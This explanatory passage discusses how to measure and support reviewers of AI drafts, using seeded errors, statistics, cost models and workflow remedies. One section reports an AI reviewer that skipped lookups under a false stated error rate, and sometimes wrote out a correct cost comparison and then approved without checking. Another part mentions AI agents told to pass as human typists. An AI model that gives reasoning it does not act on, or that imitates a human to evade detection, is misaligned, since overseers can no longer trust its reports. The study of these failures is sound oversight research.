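Ranking the reviewers by edit rate puts B first, with 60 percent against C's 8 percent. B's edits may have made the drafts more pleasant to read, but B released as many errors as A, who did no work. C ranks first on both sources opened and errors caught. The number of approvals doesn't distinguish the three reviewers, because each eventually approved all 100 drafts.

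Another reviewer, D, has heard that management counts opened sources, so D opens every source, closes it at once and approves the draft. D and C rank equally in the source log and can be told apart only by the number of errors they catch.

In ordinary work, the manager doesn't know that 10 of the drafts are defective, and she learns of an error only when someone complains. If readers notice 30 percent of the released errors, she will hear of about three from A, three from B, and one or none from C. The difference correctly suggests that C catches more errors, but it is too small to judge anyone by, and the complaints may take months to arrive. She would find out sooner by planting the errors herself.

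### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A seeded error is a mistake deliberately placed in a draft that reaches the reviewer in the usual way. Someone outside the review team takes a draft whose facts they have already verified, saves the correct text, and changes one detail. The organization records whether the reviewer finds the error, so it can count misses, as with the simulated patient messages. No other signal in the table makes this possible before the draft is released.

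A reviewer who sends a draft back because of its tone hasn't caught a wrong figure, so scoring has to account for the reasons given. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) compared each forged file with the genuine original and counted a reviewer's suspicion as supported only if at least one stated reason matched an alteration. One of the study's three reviewers later reported mislabeled results and changed 18 verdicts from "Suspicious" to "Clear", so a recorded verdict may not be the one the reviewer intended.

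The organization should also count false alarms on sound drafts. Otherwise, someone who objects to everything will have a perfect catch rate.

Small numbers of seeds give very uncertain results. If a reviewer catches 3 out of 20, her measured rate is 15 percent, but she may have been lucky or unlucky with those 20. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95 percent Wilson interval, where p is the share caught, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96:

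(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.15 and n = 20, the interval is (0.246 ± 0.184) ÷ 1.192, or about 5 to 36 percent. The reviewer might therefore miss nearly everything or catch more than a third. Catching 15 out of 100 would give the same 15 percent rate but narrow the interval to about 9 to 23 percent.

Twenty seeds are far too few to rank colleagues with similar rates. Large differences show up with fewer seeds. Reviewer C's 8 out of 10 gives an interval of about 49 to 94 percent, which doesn't overlap with the 0 to 28 percent for Reviewer B's 0 out of 10. Pooling a whole team's results gives a more precise figure without identifying anyone. All these calculations assume that the seeds are independent and about equally hard to find.

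How well a catch rate applies to real errors depends on how closely the seeded errors resemble them. Airports have long tested security officers by projecting stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags and recording how many the officers detect. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 of these images. The officers judged that 24 percent contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26 percent showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems.

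Officers at that airport detected 88 percent of the projected items. If some of them had learned to look for the flaws, that figure would overstate how well they find real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose, since about two-thirds of the images looked realistic. Officers found flaws or unrealistic scenarios in 65 percent of the images projected onto loose items in a tray, but in only 8 percent of those projected onto bags.

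The equivalent in a document would be a typo on an otherwise polished page, or a percentage above 100. An organization will learn more from mistakes its AI drafts have actually contained, such as an outdated figure or a real case with a false quotation. It should also delete some information from the drafts. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. In all seven that every system missed, Litvak had removed information instead of inserting a mistake.

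People may not share this weakness. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the doctors in the simulation of patient messages caught omissions about as often as objective errors, although they missed most of both. The comparison between the doctors and the AI systems is only indicative, because they had different tasks. An organization can test its own reviewers by planting both kinds of error, but it still won't know how its mix of planted errors compares with the errors in real drafts. Litvak also lists this as unknown.

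Planted errors can do harm if they are released. A hospital that puts a wrong dose into a live message is relying on the reviewer it suspects of not checking. A safer design would have the software block the release of any draft with a planted error, whatever the reviewer decides. After the decision, the software would restore the correct text, keep the reviewer's other edits, and have a second person confirm the result. The false version should also stay out of the patient's record and any other file that colleagues might consult. Planted errors are unsuitable for urgent work, where even a short delay could hurt someone, and for systems that can't reliably block a release. Those cases call for a separate test on past drafts, though reviewers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

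Before the program starts, managers should tell reviewers that some drafts will contain planted errors, roughly how many, who will see the results and what consequences may follow, without revealing which drafts. An employee's consent means little if refusing would damage her career, so it would be better to agree on these rules with staff representatives as well. At many European airports, officers who miss the minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. With only 20 planted errors, a reviewer could fall below such a minimum through bad luck, so managers have good reason to offer help or collect more data before imposing a penalty.

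### Objections to measuring reviewers

Experts often check a draft against what they already know, which leaves no lookup in the log. The doctors at Irvine who removed a spouse's transplant from a patient's note didn't need to look anything up. A list of "reviewers with no source access" would include both them and people who had never read their notes. Missing lookups are therefore a reason to ask a reviewer how she checked, not proof that she didn't. Seeded errors can partly settle whether she checked, because an expert who relies on memory will still catch errors that contradict what she knows. They may also show her where her memory is less reliable than she thought.

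Good drafts need few edits. Reviewer C changed only 8 drafts because 90 of the others were sound. A manager who expected changes to a third of all drafts would be asking C to alter about 25 pages for no reason, and each unnecessary edit could introduce an error. The only good answer to this objection is to stop using the edit rate as a target. A low rate is suspicious only when someone has found errors in the drafts that went through unchanged.

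Staff who know what management counts may produce more of it, for instance by making token edits. Evidence on how often reviewers do this is thin, and developers at the software company with a pull-request target didn't appear to split up their work to reach it. But faking a detailed log is getting easier. *Humanly* (2026) describes a writing editor that records how a text was produced, and a test in which AI agents wrote essays in that editor, some with instructions to behave like a person. The paper also presents a detector of non-human typing, with a threshold set to keep false accusations low, which necessarily lets more of the fakes through. With 17 human and 20 agent submissions, the test was too small to show how such a detector would perform in an office.

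Some signals are harder to fake than others. A reviewer can lengthen the recorded review time by leaving a window open, but the simplest way to catch realistic seeded errors is to check the drafts. Combining signals also helps, as Meta did when it paired a measure of speed with one of attention. People have less reason to manipulate a figure that leads to a conversation about workload than one that determines their bonus.

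Logging is a form of surveillance, and staff have good reason to object to some of it. A record of every keystroke would reveal when an employee rested, hesitated or wrote slowly because she was ill, and would add little to what the versions and opened sources already show. But some record is hard to avoid when the work involves significant decisions about people. ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) tells organizations to record how a human was involved in each decision. ICO's *Human review* recommends logging when and why reviewers override the AI, and suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

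Under the same guidance, employers should give reviewers a manageable caseload, and staff can use logs to demand one. If an expert receives 160 hours of reading in a 40-hour week, like the reviewer in the example based on Tate and Yang's article, the record shows that the manager assigned an impossible job. An organization can limit the intrusion by logging only versions, approvals and opened sources, deleting the details after a fixed period, and reporting results by team. None of this guidance settles whether reviewers work better or worse when they know about the logging.

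### An order of inspection for someone with a log

The quickest and most certain tests should come first, because they may make the rest unnecessary.

1. Find out what each entry means. Ask whether "opened" includes previews, whether the clock stops when the reviewer switches windows, and whether several people share an account. Remove entries made by bots.
2. Compare the approved version with the released one. If they differ in substance, nobody has signed off on the released text, however careful the review was.
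3. Apply the time test to the total time across all visits. Mark approvals that were too fast for a full reading, and look for long runs of decisions a few seconds apart.
4. Split the remaining decisions by outcome, type of draft and reviewer. A reasonable average may combine careful approvals with automatic refusals.
5. Ignore the total edit distance and read the changes to figures, names, negations and words of certainty. Then see whether the reviewer opened a source or asked a question about those claims.
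6. Draw a random sample of drafts that the reviewer approved unchanged, and check their claims against the sources. Include the fast approvals and the slow ones. This takes longer than any of the previous steps, but it is the only one that shows what the reviewer missed.
7. Talk to the reviewers before reaching a conclusion. Give them a particular draft and ask how they knew that its main claim was true. Someone who checked it on paper or from memory can usually explain how, and someone who had 90 seconds per draft can explain that too.
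8. If the answer is still unclear, plant errors in future drafts, with the safeguards described above, and wait until there are enough results to distinguish poor checking from bad luck.

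## Why reviewers stop checking, and workflows designed to prevent it

A reviewer who approves a draft after 90 seconds may be careless or may have made a reasonable decision. Checking takes time, most drafts may be sound, and the errors she misses often harm someone else. *Counting the Bandages* treats checking as such a decision and calculates how long a reviewer should spend on a draft.

### When a check is worth its cost

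Suppose each AI draft contains at most one serious error. The calculation needs four quantities, shown here with the paper's example values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of drafts that contain an error | Varies |
| k | Average time needed to find an error that is there | 5 minutes |
| R | Time needed to repair an error before release | 10 minutes |
| c | Time needed to deal with an error after release | 600 minutes |

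If a draft contains an error, a reviewer who searches steadily for V minutes has a 1 − e^(−V/k) chance of finding it. In the example, the first five minutes would catch 63 percent of errors, and another five would raise that only to 86 percent.

If 10 percent of drafts contain an error, the first minute has about a 2 percent chance of finding one (10 percent divided by 5). Finding an error saves 590 minutes, because the repair takes 10 minutes instead of 600. The first minute of checking therefore saves about 12 minutes on average. Later minutes save less, and the reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute. She reaches that point after

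V = k × ln(q(c − R)/k)

minutes, or 12.3 minutes in this example. If q is below k/(c − R), which is 0.85 percent here, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and she should approve the draft unchecked.

But reviewers rarely know the true error rate, so they act on what they believe it to be. The next table applies the paper's formulas to drafts with a true error rate of 10 percent. The last column includes the costs of checking, repairs and released errors.

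| Error rate the reviewer believes | Minutes of checking | Errors released per 1,000 drafts | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 4 | 19 minutes |
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 | 8 | 18 minutes |
| 3% | 6.3 | 28 | 24 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 | 85 | 52 minutes |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100 | 60 minutes |

A reviewer who believes the error rate is 1 percent finishes more than 11 minutes sooner than one who knows the true rate, so a manager who measures only review time would prefer her. But once someone has dealt with the errors she released, the organization has spent about 33 minutes more per draft overall. Overestimating the error rate wastes much less time, only about a minute for a reviewer who believes it is 20 percent.

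A more accurate AI doesn't necessarily lead to fewer released errors either. If the AI's true error rate falls from 10 to 2 percent and the reviewer knows it, she cuts her checking to about four minutes and still releases about 8 errors per 1,000 drafts. Released errors decline only when the error rate falls below 0.85 percent, at which point she stops checking altogether.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer counts all the time lost to a released error. If she expects to lose only 60 of the 600 minutes herself, her threshold rises from 0.85 percent to 10 percent. She could then know the true error rate and still see no reason to check.

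The exact minutes depend on simplifying assumptions, such as a steady search with no false alarms. A different search pattern changes the numbers, but a reviewer who underestimates the error rate still never checks more than one who knows it, and releases at least as many errors.

### An AI reviewer that checked everything or nothing

*Counting the Bandages* tested part of this account on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up any of the nine financial figures in a draft. The reviewer was told that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error.

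When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but not gradually, as the formula predicts. In 96 percent of 120 reviews, it looked up either all nine figures or none. At an error rate of 2 percent, it looked up none in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5 percent, it looked up all nine in about half of the reviews, and at 10 percent or higher, it did so in every review.

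In another test, 30 percent of the drafts contained a planted error, but the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3 percent. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it had the true rate, and it checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts. A wrong figure remained in 22.5 percent of the released drafts, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate.

Given the false error rate, the AI reviewer was right to skip the check. At 3 percent, the expected loss is 18 minutes per draft (3 percent of ten hours), which is less than the 27 minutes a full check takes. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so it missed errors because it hadn't looked. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

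This experiment tested one AI model and no people. The model had the costs written into its instructions, whereas a doctor or consultant has to guess them.

### Whether people make the same calculation

People describe a similar trade-off. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants adjusted their oversight of AI to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. The stakes and their confidence correspond to c and q in the calculation, but interest doesn't appear in it. Some participants hadn't chosen to stop overseeing the AI properly and didn't notice at the time that they had. They could keep prompting it or approving its actions while checking only whether the final result worked, which is engagement without interrogation.

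*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured how often people checked an AI's answers. With a display that showed the AI's uncertainty about relations within its answer, participants clicked source links about 20 percent of the time when the answer was wrong and 12 percent when it was right. They also searched the web more often when the answer was wrong. Without an uncertainty display, their checking didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The display apparently helped people choose which answers to check, as the calculation would suggest, but they usually didn't open the links even when the answer was wrong.

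Timing data from the large consulting experiment also fit the account. On a business problem chosen to be too difficult for GPT-4, consultants without AI were correct 84.5 percent of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it were correct 60 percent of the time and took 26.2 minutes. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that using the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct later. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much or seen little at stake in an experiment, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

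Reviewers may also misjudge their own skill. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed participants in three waves and found that their confidence in verifying AI solutions exceeded their ability to spot wrong ones. Someone who thinks she can find an error in one minute when she needs five will stop too soon, even if she knows how often the AI is wrong.

### When radiologists knew the AI's answer would stay on file

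An earlier experiment suggests that keeping records can influence reviewers. Between September 2020 and January 2022, six radiologists read the same 90 chest x-rays in four sessions, usually months apart, and decided which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. For the other three, the researchers made up results, 12 of the 90 deliberately wrong, and presented them as the output of an AI program.

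Before two of those sessions, the researchers said the AI's results would be kept on file, and before another they said the results would not be kept. In one of the sessions with saved results, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the supposed AI called an x-ray abnormal. One radiologist doubted the cover story, so the researchers analyzed data from only the other five.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | Unneeded scans recommended when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
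|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result not kept | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, suspicious area boxed | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Most clearly, wrong AI results led radiologists to make errors they had mostly avoided on their own. The effect of keeping the results on file is less certain. Doing so significantly increased unneeded scans, but the difference in missed cancers could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that a radiologist may find it safer to agree with the AI if a record will show the disagreement. That pressure could be stronger with real patients and possible lawsuits.

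The box significantly reduced missed cancers but not unneeded scans. The drop in missed cancers seems surprising, because x-rays that the AI had wrongly called normal had no box. The researchers think the boxes on other x-rays may have saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the rest. But the boxed session always came last, so practice might explain some of the improvement. The missed-cancer figures also come from just four x-rays and five radiologists. The much larger 2026 study of chest CT scans doesn't resolve this, because it didn't compare alerts with and without a marked region.

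A hospital that deleted the AI's results to encourage disagreement would lose the evidence it needs to investigate mistakes. It could instead keep the results and make clear that a reasoned disagreement won't count against anyone, though the experiment didn't test that approach.

### When drafts arrive faster than people can check them

Other reviewers know that a draft needs checking but don't have time to check it. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, real review is possible only if the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs doesn't exceed the time reviewers have.

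Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example needs 12.3 minutes per draft, but the number of drafts doubles, leaving her only about six minutes for each. By the same search formula, she lets through about 30 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 8. With twice as many drafts, the total rises from 8 to 60.

An organization may not notice that review has weakened if approvals continue at the usual pace. Before release, it mainly records the errors reviewers catch, so weaker review can make the drafts look better. If reviewers resort to deciding in batches or by reputation, they may approve a report because it comes from a well-known firm and reject an unknown applicant with a sound case.

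Evidence from patent offices supports one step in this argument. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, studied patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Once promoted, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average.

Hiring more reviewers may only delay the problem. If the total work grows by 30 percent a year and the number of reviewers doubles, the workload per reviewer returns to its original level in about 2.6 years. Better AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the share of bad approvals, the number of bad approvals still rises by half.

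This argument applies mainly where anyone can submit and the number of submissions keeps growing, as in patent offices and scientific journals. A hospital department with a fairly stable number of patients may be able to keep up by adding staff.

### What it takes to verify a fact

The five minutes in the example would be far too short to check some facts. For *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 lawyers who handle company transactions and compliance. The lawyers described their own methods, and 15 of them had three and a half years' experience or less, so senior lawyers might describe the work differently.

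To establish who owns a company, for example, a lawyer may start with an official register and compare it with contracts and financial records the client supplied. She may then interview executives and former shareholders, some of whom are hard to reach. For a stock market listing, lawyers may also visit the company's premises to confirm that its operations and assets match the documents.

One lawyer explained that a missing register entry may mean that there is nothing to record or that the website hasn't published the information yet. Thirteen of the 18 said that companies may select even their public information to look good, so it needs comparing with other records. Some shareholders hide that they hold shares on someone else's behalf. A reviewer who only checked that an AI draft matched the client's documents would miss this.

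One lawyer described looking up the official text of every regulation an AI tool cited and checking the tool's interpretation against it. Han and colleagues report that this can take longer than doing the research by hand. Still, ten lawyers said AI saved time or effort on routine documents. Others used it to suggest search terms or list risks in an unfamiliar industry, where a wrong suggestion does little harm because the lawyers do the research themselves.

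If finding an error takes an hour on average instead of five minutes, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile rises from 0.85 percent to about 10 percent. These lawyers check anyway because a mistake can lead to fines or long disputes, and because they are personally accountable for it.

### Six remedies and how far researchers have tested them

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
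| Record your own judgment before seeing the AI's | Built into software, but not tested there on people | Much of the time that AI was meant to save |
| Link each claim to its source | Partly tested on people, who opened few links | Building and maintaining accurate links |
| Write a reason for accepting the draft | Proposed | A few minutes per draft, and stock answers |
| Separate the drafter from the checker | One small test on AI models, with no errors to find | A second person's time |
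| Limit the number of drafts | Simulated | Delays and a backlog |
| Check a random sample in depth | Supported by statistics, but not tested as a workflow | Errors in the other drafts |

*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes software for evaluating documents such as grant proposals. Reviewers must complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's, so they have an answer of their own to compare with it. The software then shows the two evaluations side by side, highlights the differences, and gives the AI's reasons with excerpts from the document.

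Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the software on one research paper and didn't measure whether the rule improved anyone's decisions. The hospital studies give the rule some indirect support. In Seoul, five of the six doctors wrote their own note on a patient and then removed the invented treatment from the draft for the same patient. But the radiologists at Urbanside also formed their own view first, and two of the three departments then mostly ignored the AI. Forming a view first can prevent blind acceptance without leading anyone to examine the disagreement.

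A full evaluation of every draft would use up much of the time that AI saves. Reviewers could instead record only the decisive point. For example, a doctor could read a patient's message and note the most likely diagnosis before the software showed its reply. This might have helped with the child who had signs of ketoacidosis, but it would need its own test.

### Making claims easier to check

Linking a claim to its source makes errors quicker to find. If a link to the exact table or paragraph cut the average search from five minutes to one, the reviewer in the example would need about four minutes per draft and would let through about 2 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 8. On these assumptions, links improve both speed and accuracy, while a more accurate AI mainly improves speed.

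But the reviewer has to open the links. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* usually didn't. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of research on oversight, reports that people treat the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Links could therefore reduce checking if they make a draft look more reliable. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools that help people judge AI answers, but it excluded responses from participants who appeared not to use the supporting information. Its results can show how well people judge answers when they use the evidence, but not how many would look at it on a busy day.

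Some of the lawyers also wanted the AI to label how reliable each claim was, such as "credibility 99%". Accurate labels would help them decide where to spend their time, but a wrong one could mislead them, as the false 3 percent figure misled the AI reviewer.

### Written reasons and separate checkers

Requiring a written reason for accepting a draft could make it harder to click "approve" without thinking, but only if the reason has to include evidence. A reviewer can write "The figures appear correct" without checking anything, but it is hard to write "Table 6 of the survey gives 14 percent" without opening table 6. Even a well-argued reason can prove little. The AI reviewer often wrote out a correct comparison of costs and then approved the draft without looking at a single figure. Reviewers' stated confidence is also weak evidence, because *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*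 reports a gap between confidence and ability.

A separate checker is less attached to the draft and may notice what its author overlooked. This can fail, as in *Johnson v. Dunn*, where each lawyer could assume that another had read the cases. The checker therefore needs specific claims to verify and should report what she compared them with.

*Counting the Bandages* tested having a cheaper AI model write drafts and Claude Sonnet 5.5 review them. This cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the drafts alone, with no gain in accuracy, because neither arrangement let any errors through. The test therefore doesn't show how useful a separate checker is when drafts contain mistakes. One result is suggestive, though. The reviewer had no information about the drafter's record, and it checked every line of all 20 drafts. An organization could likewise withhold the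 drafter's name and reputation from a human checker, which would also make it harder to judge a document by who sent it. This would need testing on drafts with known errors, as would the separate judge models proposed for consultants.

### Fewer drafts, or a sample checked in depth

Limiting volume leaves enough time for each review. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes a cap on total review hours, a limit on submissions per person, and a score based on countable features such as length and the number of references. Unfinished work would wait until the next period. Submissions above the limits would require extra time from a verified person, such as two hours of waiting at an office, multiplied by how far the score exceeds the threshold.

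In simulations, this design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. The advantage largely disappeared if applicants learned to evade the score within about six years. These results depend on assumed growth rates. No institution has tried the full design, but existing fees show how people might respond to it. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. An office that limits the number of reports may receive longer ones.

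Limits also burden the people who have to wait. Well-funded applicants could hire others to wait for them, while waiting would be harder for someone who has a disability or lives far away. Within a company, a manager can simply assign fewer drafts to each reviewer, which the overloaded experts in the Wellington interviews would probably have welcomed. The company then has to accept slower output or pay for more reviewers.

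When nobody can check every draft, reviewers can check a random sample in depth to estimate how often the AI is wrong. Knowing this also helps them avoid the false confidence in the first example. If the organization plans to leave the other drafts unchecked, it needs a large sample. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below a given threshold, the number of drafts reviewers must check thoroughly is about 3 divided by the threshold, and none can contain an error. For the 0.85 percent threshold, that is about 352 drafts.

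A low measured error rate can justify less review. The cheaper model in *Counting the Bandages* produced 140 financial briefs without an error, which put its error rate below 2.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Checking every figure was worthwhile only if the rate was above 4.5 percent, so at those stakes the organization could have stopped. The result applies only to similar work from the same model, so the organization would have to start counting again if it changed the model or the type of brief. Checking only a sample also leaves any errors in the other drafts uncorrected, which is acceptable for a brief that somebody can fix later but not for a drug dose.
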